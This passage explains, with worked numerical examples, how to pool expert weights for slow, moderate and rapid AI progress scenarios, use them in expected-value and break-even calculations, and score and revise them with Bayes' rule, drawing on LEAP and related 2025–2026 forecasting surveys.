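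Geometric pooling fails when someone answers 0%, because one zero makes the product zero whatever everyone else says. Adamczewski couldn't use it on the AI Impacts data, in which many respondents' curves were practically at 0% or 100% in almost any given year. A publisher can replace zeros with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result. If nine people give rapid progress 20% and the tenth person gives it 0%, the pooled weight is about 15% if the publisher replaces the zero with 1%, 13% with 0.1%, and 10% with 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is 18% and doesn't require replacing the zero.

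The arithmetic mean is usually the better default for a published set of scenario weights, because some people answer 0% and publishers revise their lists of scenarios. Geometric pooling suits a small team of careful forecasters who answer a single yes-or-no question and update their answers often, since the question has no scenarios to regroup and the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter.

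### What an average hides

Every pooling rule gives a single figure for each scenario, however far apart the answers were. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the AI experts were people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and the middle half of them gave slow progress between 16.5% and 60%. The economists were about as divided, with a middle half from 16.8% to 60%, so many of them gave weights far from their mean of 38.6%. Opinions on rapid progress were closer together, partly because most people gave it a low weight. The middle half of superforecasters gave it between 5% and 15%.

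An average can describe a view that hardly anyone holds. When Adamczewski plotted researchers' probabilities that machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. He recommends always showing the range of the middle half of the answers, and is more confident in this than in any of his other changes to the analysis. The median respondent gives full automation by 2048 a 20% probability, but the middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 60%.

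The spread of a panel's answers shows how much its members disagree, which is different from how uncertain each member is. If everyone gives rapid progress a 50% probability, they agree completely, but none of them knows what will happen. If half say 5% and half say 95%, the average is still 50%, but each person is fairly sure. The second panel's organiser should find out what the two halves disagree about, because a new fact or a better argument might settle it.

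When people forecast a number, one can measure both parts. If the publisher averages their probability curves, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the pooled curve is

pooled variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The average variance measures uncertainty, and the variance of the means measures disagreement. The analyst's belief about the best AI test score in 2030 has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. A colleague is equally uncertain but expects a score of 90. The average variance is 20² = 400. Their means are each 20 points from the midpoint of 70, so the variance of the means is also 400. The pooled variance is the sum, 800, half from uncertainty and half from disagreement, and the pooled standard deviation is about 28.

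The variation in the LEAP experts' forecasts divides in almost the same proportions. Across all the questions that let the experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to uncertainty within individual forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. More agreement among the experts could therefore remove at most about half of the variation.

The proportions of uncertainty and disagreement differ considerably between subjects. Karger and colleagues found that uncertainty accounted for about 80% of the variation in economists' forecasts of growth, employment and similar outcomes. Economists have decades of data on growth, and the survey showed it to them, which may have kept their central forecasts close together. Uncertainty accounted for much less of the variation where past data are less helpful. In AI experts' forecasts of the share of American adults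 in the labour force in 2050, it accounted for only 38%, and disagreement for 62%.

The same analysis separates disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about what would follow. For growth in 2030, the economists' different weights for rapid progress accounted for only 0.3% of the variation, while their different forecasts for the same scenario accounted for 16.1%. One reason is that they expected growth to differ little between the scenarios, with medians of 2.0% under slow progress and 3.3% under rapid progress, so even large differences in the weights barely affect the growth forecast.

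Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about economics and much less about AI. They concede that two people may have imagined different AI systems under the same label, so some of the 16.1% could be disagreement about AI. They doubt this happened much, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

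### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

When forecasters give whole distributions, a publisher can pool the curves before dividing them into scenarios. It can average the *probabilities*, such as each person's chance of a score below 35, or the *quantiles*, which are the scores at the same point on each person's curve, such as the 10th percentile. In the table, which uses the two analysts who expect scores of 50 and 90, slow progress means a score below 35 and rapid progress means 70 or more.

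| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst, mean 50 | 23% | 61% | 16% | 20 |
| Second analyst, mean 90 | 0.3% | 16% | 84% | 20 |
| Average of probabilities | 11% | 39% | 50% | 28 |
| Average of quantiles | 4% | 46% | 50% | 20 |

Both pooled curves have a mean of 70, but averaging the quantiles cuts the weight of slow progress from 11% to 4%. The resulting curve lies midway between the analysts' own curves and is as narrow as each of them, so their disagreement doesn't widen it. If the second analyst expected a score of 200, the standard deviation would still be 20.

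Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that the two methods always give the same mean, with the narrower curve always coming from averaging quantiles. They also compared the methods on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects forecasts of American growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better both when the average of the probabilities was too narrow and when it was too wide. Averaging probabilities can make a curve too wide even if everyone's forecasts are sound, because it adds people's disagreement to the uncertainty each has already allowed for. Taylor and Meng call averaging probabilities the most common way to combine experts' probabilities and count this extra spread among its limitations.

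Cooke found the opposite in 49 studies in which experts also answered questions from their own field with known answers. He tested whether the true values fell between the stated percentiles about as often as they should. At the usual 5% significance level, the averaged quantiles failed in 28 studies and the averaged probabilities failed in two, probably because averaging the quantiles produced curves that were too narrow. Cooke warns that this narrowing can be severe when the experts' curves barely overlap.

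Each result may be right for its own kind of panel. Professional forecasters of next year's growth share much of their data and seldom differ by much, so their disagreement adds little information. Experts on AI in 2030 can differ as widely as the two analysts, and that gap is a sign of how little anyone knows. A publisher whose scenarios include the extremes should therefore average probabilities, or at least print both results.

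Karger and colleagues used a variant of each method for their economic forecasts. For their main results, they took the median of everyone's 10th percentiles, and did the same for the 50th and 90th, which largely leaves disagreement out of the range. To show the disagreement, they also averaged the probability curves. For growth in 2030 under rapid progress, the economists' range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 1.2% to 5.5% using medians and 1.2% to 6.4% using the averaged curves. Both ranges are useful for judging how wrong the economists could be.

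### Whose weights count

A pooled figure also depends on who answered. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to a survey that took eight hours on average, and 147 finished it, about 3%. The economists among them were younger, less experienced and more often based in Europe than those invited. The researchers corrected for this by **reweighting**, which gives each person's answer a multiplier:

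multiplier = group's share of the people invited / group's share of the people who answered

If North Americans were 50% of the people invited but only 30% of those who answered, adjusting the answers to match the invited group would count each North American's answer 50 / 30 ≈ 1.67 times and everyone else's 50 / 70 ≈ 0.71 times. If North Americans gave rapid progress 20% on average and the others gave it 10%, the pooled weight would rise from 13% to 15%.

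The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and continent, which made their growth forecasts slightly more cautious and had a larger effect on their forecasts of how many people will work. Reweighting can only correct for features the organiser recorded. Economists who will spend eight hours on a survey about AI may take the subject more seriously than colleagues of the same age on the same continent, and weighting by age or continent can't correct for that. The other groups were too small to reweight, so their averages describe only the people who answered.

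When groups differ in size, the combined average depends on whether each person or each group counts equally. The general public gave rapid progress 18.1% on average, the economists 14.0% and the superforecasters 12.6%. Counting every person equally gives 17.1%, because the 401 members of the public far outnumber the 69 economists and 38 superforecasters. Counting every group equally gives 14.9%. An average for "all experts" can depend on the same choice. Economists make up 57% of the experts in this survey but only 23% of those who answered a shorter version that LEAP ran in February 2026, so the two overall figures for experts describe quite different mixes of people.

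There is no neutral way to choose between experts and superforecasters. Experts know more about AI or the economy, while superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups largely agreed in LEAP's first three rounds, and that the experts tended to expect more progress where they differed. A publisher should print the two groups' answers separately. If it also wants a combined figure, it should decide how much each group counts before seeing the answers, so that it can't choose the split that gives the result it prefers.

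Basing the shares on past accuracy is less arbitrary. In his 49 studies, Cooke also tried giving more weight to experts whose earlier answers had been accurate and precise. These weighted averages scored best in 40 studies, compared with five for the equal average of probabilities and four for the average of quantiles. The comparison is biased in their favour, because he set the experts' weights using the same questions on which he scored the results. To use this method for AI scenarios, an organiser would need AI questions that experts had answered before the results were known, and enough of them to tell skill from luck.

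## Calculating with the weights

With one pooled set of weights, an economist can combine separate growth forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress into a single forecast. A ministry can use the same weights to work out whether a precaution against rapid progress is worth its cost. The arithmetic is simple, but the result is wrong if the weights and the forecasts refer to different things.

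### Two laws and their condition

The **law of total probability** builds the chance of an event E from its chance in each scenario S:

P(E) = P(S₁) × P(E given S₁) + P(S₂) × P(E given S₂) + …

The **law of total expectation** does the same for the expected value of a quantity X, such as growth or the cost of a flood:

E[X] = P(S₁) × E[X given S₁] + P(S₂) × E[X given S₂] + …

Both laws require the scenarios to form a partition. Each weight must also refer to the same set of outcomes as the forecast it multiplies.

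In the analyst's forecast of the best AI test score in 2030, the best-match weight for rapid progress is 23%. That weight covers every score above 65, but the rapid-progress story has a score of 80. A ministry expects AI to displace 100,000 workers for every point above 60, or 2 million workers at a score of 80. If it multiplies 2 million by 23%, rapid progress adds 460,000 to the expected total. But the average score in the region above 65 is only 76.6 on the analyst's curve, which means 1.66 million displaced workers, so the correct contribution is about 380,000. The ministry's figure is a fifth too high because it applies the weight of the whole region to the outcome at a single point in it.

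Survey designers can reduce this error by asking "How many workers will AI displace if a panel judges rapid progress the best match?", which is about the region, rather than "How many workers will AI displace in the world described above?", which is about the story.

### Economists' growth forecasts

Karger and colleagues asked economists for every part of this sum and also for the total, so anyone can compare the two. For average annual growth in American GDP over the five years to 2050, the economists' median forecasts were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.8% under moderate progress and 3.5% under rapid progress. With their mean weights, the sum is

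0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.8% + 0.140 × 3.5% ≈ 2.6%

Their median forecast with no scenario assumed was 2.5%. The same calculation works about as well for several other outcomes in 2050.

| Economists' median forecast for 2050 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Forecast with no scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Adults in the labour force | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
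| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| AI's share of American electricity use | 5.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.0% |

This is reassuring, because economists who ignored their weights would probably have produced larger gaps, but it doesn't prove that these economists were consistent. The law of total expectation applies to one person's expected values, whereas the table combines mean weights with median forecasts, and the median in each column may come from a different economist.

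The weighted average of the scenario medians can differ widely from the median overall forecast even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters each give slow and fast progress a 50% chance. The first expects growth of 1% under slow progress and 5% under fast, the second 3% under both, and the third 3% and 5%, so their overall forecasts are 3%, 3% and 4%. The medians for the two scenarios are 3% and 5%, which average 4%, but the median overall forecast is 3%. The AI experts' growth forecasts for 2050 have a similar gap, since their weighted scenario medians give 3.7% while their median overall forecast was 3.0%. That gap could come from inconsistent answers or from mixing medians and means, and the cause can't be determined from the group figures.

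A gap can appear even if a publisher uses means throughout, because people who think rapid progress is likely may also expect more growth from it. Karger and colleagues give an example with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, or 4.4% overall. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4% respectively, or about 2.8% overall. The average of their overall forecasts is about 3.6%. Averaging their probabilities and growth forecasts separately gives a 25% chance of rapid progress, with growth of 7% if it happens and 2.2% if it doesn't, which combine to 3.4%.

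The remedy is to weight each person's forecast for a scenario by the probability she gives that scenario. The first forecaster's growth forecast under rapid progress then counts four times as much as the second's, so the average forecast for that scenario becomes 7.6% and the total is again 3.6%. An organiser who has the individual answers can get the same result by calculating each person's total and averaging the totals.

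Ranges can also be inconsistent even when the averages agree closely. Someone might give rapid progress 40%, expect growth of 6% under it, and forecast 2.5% overall with a standard deviation of one point. Rapid progress alone would add at least 0.4 × (6 − 2.5)² = 4.9 to the variance of her overall forecast, but a standard deviation of one point means a variance of 1, so her numbers are inconsistent whatever she believes about the other scenarios. Karger and colleagues write that 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts failed a test of this kind, depending on the question, though their appendix table gives about 6% to 16%. They say some failures may come from the curves they fitted to the answers.

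The overall forecast of 2.5% growth already includes all three scenarios, but Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* (2026), an article for investors, describes it as growth "in the baseline scenario". An investor who mistook it for a fourth scenario and weighted it alongside the other three would count those three twice.

The growth forecast hardly depends on the weights. Moving weight from one scenario to another changes the average by

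weight moved × (value in the scenario that gains − value in the scenario that loses)

If the economists raised their weight for rapid progress from 14% to 28% and took those 14 points from slow progress, expected growth in 2050 would rise by about 0.2 percentage points (0.14 × the 1.5-point difference in growth between the two scenarios). The choice between 14% and 28% therefore matters little to someone who only needs the expected growth rate.

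### What a story's own value leaves out

Many people simplify the calculation by using each scenario's value for its whole region. For the analyst's three scenarios, with scores of 30, 50 and 80 and best-match weights of 31%, 46% and 23%, this gives a mean of 50.6, close to her curve's mean of 50. The standard deviation is about 18 instead of 20, which also looks harmless.

The calculation goes wrong at the extremes. A certain kind of harm, such as AI that can defeat every existing computer defence, might arise only at scores above 90. None of the three stories has a score that high, so the calculation gives the harm a probability of zero, while the analyst's curve gives it 2.3%. If the harm would cost £100 billion, the ministry has left £2.3 billion of expected losses out of its budget.

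The same shortcut can exaggerate a danger. If the harm instead arises at scores above 75, the shortcut counts the rapid story's full 23%, although the true chance of a score above 75 is about 11%. Moving the threshold from 79 to 81 would cut the calculated risk from 23% to zero, while the true chance would fall only from about 7% to 6%.

Replacing each story's score with the average for its region doesn't solve this. The averages are 27.2, 52.2 and 76.6, and with the same weights they give a mean of exactly 50, but the standard deviation is still 18 and no score is above 90. The ministry has to estimate how likely the harm is within each region. A score above 65 has about a 10% chance of being above 90, and multiplying that by the region's weight of 0.23 gives the correct 2.3%.

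The error is smaller when the cost rises smoothly with the score. If the cost is £1 billion at a score of 50 and doubles with every ten points, the three stories give an expected cost of £2.4 billion and the full curve gives £2.6 billion. Three stories are often enough to estimate an average, but a planner who cares about a cut-off needs the probability of crossing it.

Reducing the economists' forecasts to the three scenario medians and their weights loses far more of the variation. Karger and colleagues merge slow and moderate progress into one scenario and calculate that about 95% of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2050 lies within the scenarios. The pooled forecast has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, but the medians and weights alone give 0.5 points, which would make growth seem four times as predictable as the economists think it is. One reason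 is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030, and much else can affect the economy in the twenty years after that.

Under rapid progress, the economists' median forecast is that 55% of American adults will be in the labour force in 2050, compared with about 62% today. But about a seventh of their pooled probability under rapid progress is on figures below 45%. If a pension system would fail at that level, the 0.14 probability of rapid progress multiplied by 1/7 gives about a 2% chance of failure from that scenario alone, and the other scenarios may add more. A planner who looked only at the three medians might conclude that the system is safe.

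### The risk of a global catastrophe

Weights matter much more when the scenarios differ by a large factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, in which respondents estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe. A catastrophe meant a five-year period in which more than 10% of the people alive at the start are killed. With a world population of over 8 billion, that is more than 800 million deaths.

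The table gives the median expert's forecasts and multiplies them by weights of 39% for slow progress and 14% for rapid progress. These illustrative weights are rounded from the economists' survey, and the people who answered the catastrophe question didn't supply them.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
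| Slow progress adds (39% weight) | 0.03% | 0.39% | 0.78% |
| Rapid progress adds (14% weight) | 0.14% | 0.70% | 1.40% |

By 2030, rapid progress adds more than four times as much risk as slow progress, although its weight is just over a third as large. By 2050 and 2100, it adds almost twice as much. The institute's headline claim is that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely as slow progress does. That is true for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the ratio is more than twelve.

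The overall risk can't be calculated from these figures, because the institute's post gives no forecast for moderate progress, which would have a weight of 47%. If the risk under moderate progress by 2030 is between 0.08% and 1%, the total is between about 0.2% and 0.6%. At the upper end, moderate progress would account for nearly three quarters of the total, so a reader who discusses only slow and rapid progress could be ignoring most of the risk.

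The weights and the risks also come from different questions, which different groups answered at different times. When LEAP asked its own experts about the three scenarios in February 2026, their median weights were 23.7% for slow progress and 20% for rapid progress, according to Karger and colleagues. With those weights, rapid progress adds over ten times as much risk by 2030 as slow progress, rather than four and a half times as much. These weights are closer to what the risk forecasters believed, though LEAP's members may have changed their minds by May.

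The 14% and the 1% also may not refer to the same futures. The 14% is a best-match weight, so it also covers worlds milder than the rapid scenario, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as AI that can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. If respondents had that full description in mind when they gave the 1%, it may be too high for the milder worlds. For example, if half of the 14% consists of milder worlds with a risk of 0.2%, rapid progress adds 0.07 × 1% + 0.07 × 0.2% = 0.084%, not 0.14%.

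Using medians probably has the opposite effect. If five experts put the risk at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.08%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.08% but the mean is 2.2%. Someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean, which is almost thirty times the median. The institute's post reports only medians for this question, so readers can't calculate the mean.

A forecast for a differently defined catastrophe can't fill these gaps. MIT Sloan reports a study in which experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause "catastrophic" outcomes if current trends continued, where "catastrophic" meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. The definition matters within LEAP's own survey too. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared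 with 5% for the global catastrophe even under rapid progress.

AI is also only part of the total risk. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Even eliminating AI risk would therefore leave a good deal of risk in both scenarios.

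### The weight at which a precaution pays

A planner often doesn't need an exact weight. She needs to know whether it is above or below the **break-even weight**, the point at which a precaution's expected benefit equals its cost. If the precaution helps only under rapid progress, the formula is

break-even weight = cost / saving if progress is rapid

By this calculation, the £1 billion retraining scheme, which saves £5 billion if the scenario happens, is worth funding only if the chance of the scenario is above 20%. The table adds three other made-up precautions and compares the chance each one needs with a weight of 14%.

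| Precaution | Cost | Saving if progress is rapid | Break-even weight | Choice at 14% | Change in weight that would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan for job centres | £10 million | £1 billion | 1% | Adopt | Down 13 points |
| Regional retraining pilot | £120 million | £1 billion | 12% | Adopt | Down 2 points |
| National retraining scheme | £1 billion | £5 billion | 20% | Reject | Up 6 points |
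| Reserve fund for lost wages | £3 billion | £6 billion | 50% | Reject | Up 36 points |

The last column shows where the weight is worth arguing about. In the economists' survey, the mean for rapid progress was 14% and the median 10%. The median for LEAP's AI industry and policy experts in February 2026 was 23%. At any of these figures, the ministry would adopt the emergency plan and reject the reserve fund. The regional pilot fails at 10% but passes at 14%, and the national scheme passes only at 23%, so the ministry should find out why the groups differ before it decides on these two.

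The estimated saving can matter as much as the weight. If the national scheme also saves £0.5 billion when progress isn't rapid, the break-even weight becomes

(cost − saving otherwise) / (saving if rapid − saving otherwise) = (1 − 0.5) / (5 − 0.5) ≈ 11%

At 14%, the ministry should now adopt the scheme, even though no forecast about AI has changed. Officials who spend far longer refining the weight than estimating the savings are probably dividing their time badly.

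If the savings differ in all three scenarios, there is no single break-even weight, because it matters where the weight goes. Suppose the national scheme saves nothing under slow progress, £1.2 billion under moderate progress and £5 billion under rapid progress. With weights of 39%, 47% and 14%, the expected saving is

0.39 × 0 + 0.47 × 1.2 + 0.14 × 5 = £1.264 billion

That is £264 million more than the scheme costs. The next table shows how far the weights can move before this margin is gone.

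| Weight moves from | Loss per point moved | Points before the scheme stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid to slow | £50 million | 5.3 |
| Rapid to moderate | £38 million | 6.9 |
| Moderate to slow | £12 million | 22 |

The ministry can be quite wrong about how to divide the weight between slow and moderate progress and still make the right choice, but a much smaller error in the weight it gives rapid progress could lead it to the wrong one.

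For a precaution against catastrophe, the break-even weight can be tiny. Suppose a £1 billion programme would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 under rapid progress, from 1% to 0.5%, and the government values avoiding one at £100 trillion. The expected saving if progress is rapid is 0.5% of £100 trillion, or £500 billion, so the programme is worth its cost if rapid progress has a chance above 0.2%. All the groups' average and median weights are well above that. A critic would do better to question whether the programme halves the risk. If it lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.999%, the expected saving falls to £1 billion and the break-even weight rises to 100%.

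These calculations treat a pound lost in one scenario as equal to a pound lost in another. That is reasonable for a government with many small programmes, since gains and losses across them will partly cancel out. A charity that would go bankrupt under rapid progress has reason to pay for protection even if the weight on that scenario is somewhat below break-even, as people do when they insure their homes.

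### Planning only for the heaviest scenario

A planner who skips these calculations and prepares only for the scenario with the largest weight ignores how much is at stake in the others. In the example of the national scheme, rapid progress has the smallest weight but provides £700 million of the £1,264 million expected saving. The largest weight can also be below 50%. The economists give moderate progress 47.4%, so they think it is slightly more likely than not that one of the other scenarios will be the best match.

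A slight difference in opinion can change which scenario has the most weight. The superforecasters in the same survey gave slow progress 45.0% and moderate progress 42.4%. A ministry that followed them and planned only for slow progress would reject the national scheme, which saves nothing in that scenario, while one that followed the economists would adopt it. If the ministry used all three of the superforecasters' weights, the expected saving would be 0.424 × 1.2 + 0.126 × 5, or about £1.14 billion, so it would adopt the scheme with either group's weights.

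The scenario with the most weight can change even when nobody's opinion does. If the survey's designers split moderate progress into two equally likely halves, each would have a weight of about 24%, and slow progress would become the economists' most heavily weighted scenario, at 38.6%. The expected saving would stay the same as long as the two halves' savings still averaged £1.2 billion.

Outcomes are uncertain within every scenario, including the one given the most weight, which is another reason to look beyond a scenario's central forecast. Karger and colleagues found that economists were least certain about growth and employment under rapid progress, and concluded that policymakers "cannot simply plan for the median outcome" if rapid progress happens. A ministry preparing for rapid progress should therefore test its pension system with 45% of adults in the labour force, as well as with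 the median forecast of 55%.

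## Checking and revising the weights

The economists gave rapid progress a 14% weight. Once someone decides which scenario best matches AI at the end of 2030, a **scoring rule** can measure how far their weights were from the outcome. Until then, a publisher can revise the weights with Bayes' rule, a formula for changing probabilities when new evidence arrives.

### Scoring the weights after the event

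The **Brier score** adds up the squared errors of a set of weights:

Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + …

Here p is a scenario's weight, and o is 1 for the scenario that came true and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that gives 100% to a wrong scenario scores 2. Rounded weights of 39% for slow, 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid progress score 0.39² + 0.47² + 0.86² ≈ 1.11 if progress turns out to be rapid.

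A forecaster can't expect to improve her score by reporting weights she doesn't believe. If she believes 39/47/14 and reports those weights, her expected score is 0.61. If she instead puts everything on moderate progress because it is the most likely scenario, she has a 53% chance of scoring 2, so her expected score is 1.06, which is worse.

The Brier score takes no account of the order of the scenarios. A forecaster who said 47/39/14 would also get 1.11 if progress were rapid, though she put less weight on the neighbouring scenario. The **ranked probability score** corrects this by using running totals:

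ranked probability score = (P₁ − O₁)² + (P₂ − O₂)² + …

P is the total weight up to and including each scenario, and O is 0 before the scenario that came true and 1 from there on. If progress is rapid, the first forecaster's running totals of 39% and 86% should both have been zero, so she scores 0.39² + 0.86² ≈ 0.89. The second scores 0.47² + 0.86² ≈ 0.96, which is worse.

| Weights (slow/moderate/rapid) | Score | If slow | If moderate | If rapid |
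|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39/47/14 | Brier | 0.61 | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| | Ranked | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| 47/39/14 | Brier | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| | Ranked | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Equal thirds | Brier | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | Ranked | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

The ranked score works only for scenarios with a natural order, such as slow, moderate and rapid progress. It does not suit the British scenarios, which differ in other ways besides how far AI advances.

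Scorers also need to know what the weights refer to. Suppose LEAP's panel votes 10% slow, 50% moderate and 40% rapid in 2030. The first-round answers of 28/49/23 were fairly close if they were predicted vote shares, with a squared error of 0.06, but they have a Brier score of 0.39 if they were probabilities of each scenario winning the vote. Weights that only show planning emphasis can't be scored, because they don't predict anything.

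Even a concrete prediction can be hard to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions its author made in January about what AI would be able to do that year. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a run of AI proofs in the summer, the author decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous after checking.

### Why one outcome says little about calibration

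A forecaster is **calibrated** if events she gives a 14% chance happen about 14% of the time. Each set of scenarios produces only one outcome, and a calibrated forecaster will see a 14% scenario come true in about one of every seven sets. Rapid progress would double the odds that someone who gave it 28% was a better forecaster than someone who gave it 14%, but it wouldn't prove that 14% was unreasonable.

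With 50 independent sets, about seven of her 14% scenarios should come true, though any number from three to twelve would be unsurprising. A survey with hundreds of respondents doesn't provide 50 independent sets, because the respondents all forecast the same outcome. Other questions about AI in 2030 provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions, because one surprise, such as a much better way to train AI systems, could change most of the answers at once.

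Short-range forecasts provide evidence sooner. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares survey forecasts for 2025 with what happened. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies' revenue to be about half of what it was. Because forecasters can overestimate progress on one measure and underestimate it on another, describing them as simply too fast or too slow can be misleading.

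### Revising the weights with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule multiplies each scenario's weight by the probability of the evidence if that scenario is the true one, called the **likelihood**. It then rescales the products to total 100%:

new weight = old weight × likelihood / sum of these products for all scenarios

Suppose that by the end of 2027 an AI system completes a set of week-long programming jobs as reliably as a professional. A forecaster assumes that this had a 10% chance if progress was slow, 30% if moderate and 60% if rapid.

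| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 39% | 47% | 14% | 100% |
| Likelihood of the evidence | 10% | 30% | 60% | |
| Product | 3.9% | 14.1% | 8.4% | 26.4% |
| New weight | 15% | 53% | 32% | 100% |

The weight on rapid progress more than doubles, but the size of the increase depends on the assumed likelihoods. A sceptic might think that companies will train their systems to pass such tests however slow general progress is, and choose likelihoods of 50%, 60% and 70%. She would then get 34/49/17 from the same old weights and evidence. Anyone who publishes revised weights should therefore print the likelihoods beside them, so that readers can dispute them.

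Forecasters differ in how much they think test scores show about how close human-level AI is. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone who thinks the scores show little can expect such AI to come late without expecting scores to rise slowly. High scores then give her little reason to change her mind.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice by mistake. If the system passes a second programming test and the forecaster applies the likelihoods of 10%, 30% and 60% again, the weight on rapid progress rises to 52%. But a system that passed the first test would probably pass a similar one in any scenario, so the likelihoods for the second result should be much closer together. No evidence can raise a weight of zero, which is a good reason not to assign one to any scenario.

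A report by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, started a dispute about likelihoods in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at less than 4%.

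The team kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This applies Bayes' rule with a likelihood of one for futures that match and zero for the rest. In the futures they kept, the median date for an AI system that can replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. The median moved later when futures also had to match a smaller estimated speed-up in May 2026, because the speed-up was growing more slowly in those that remained. The team also considered why its model had been wrong, since a result that is very unlikely under a model is also evidence against the model. After using several other methods as well, all the forecasters concluded that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

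The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but thought much of it should have come before METR's finding, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. He put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by another critic, Naam, cites two economists who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, though they don't settle how much AI contributed. If they are right, the acceleration would be fairly likely even in a slower future, so METR's finding should move the weights less.

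### How quickly the published weights age

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) collected the economists' weights between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, and LEAP's first round is older. Anyone using either set in December 2026 is relying on beliefs from before most of that year's AI systems came out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update covers a LEAP round held between 20 April and 11 May. The institute asked the panel when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive, but its post on the main results gives no date. The post does give a median date of 2050 for AGI, which readers could mistake for the answer. Its definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and allows a system to cost up to five times as much as the people it replaces, whereas LEAP's scenarios include household robots and allow no extra cost.

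The 2050 date is also conditional. It is the median year if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. If one person held both beliefs, their overall chance by 2050 would be 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The conditional forecast reaches 75% by 2065, or 60% overall, so the overall chance would pass 50% only in the later 2050s.

The same round repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be in 2040. The question uses a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute compared answers from the same 264 experts and superforecasters, so the rise doesn't come from a change in who answered. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out the danger of mistaking such a change for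 a change in opinion. The result suggests that weights from 2025 now give slow progress too much probability, but it can't be converted into new percentages for the three scenarios.

One forecast looked out of date within days. Panelists predicted the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. All three groups gave medians between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

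Such results don't show that one of LEAP's scenarios has arrived. Naam reports that at 80% success, AI completes real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment for faulty tasks. Estimates based on test scores are 33 times the OpenAI figure, or nearly nine hours. In the slow scenario, AI does about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, so AI appears to have passed that level on the test-based estimates and to be far below it on the real research tasks. Neither measures freelance work, and LEAP also requires roughly the reliability of a professional, which may be higher than 80%.

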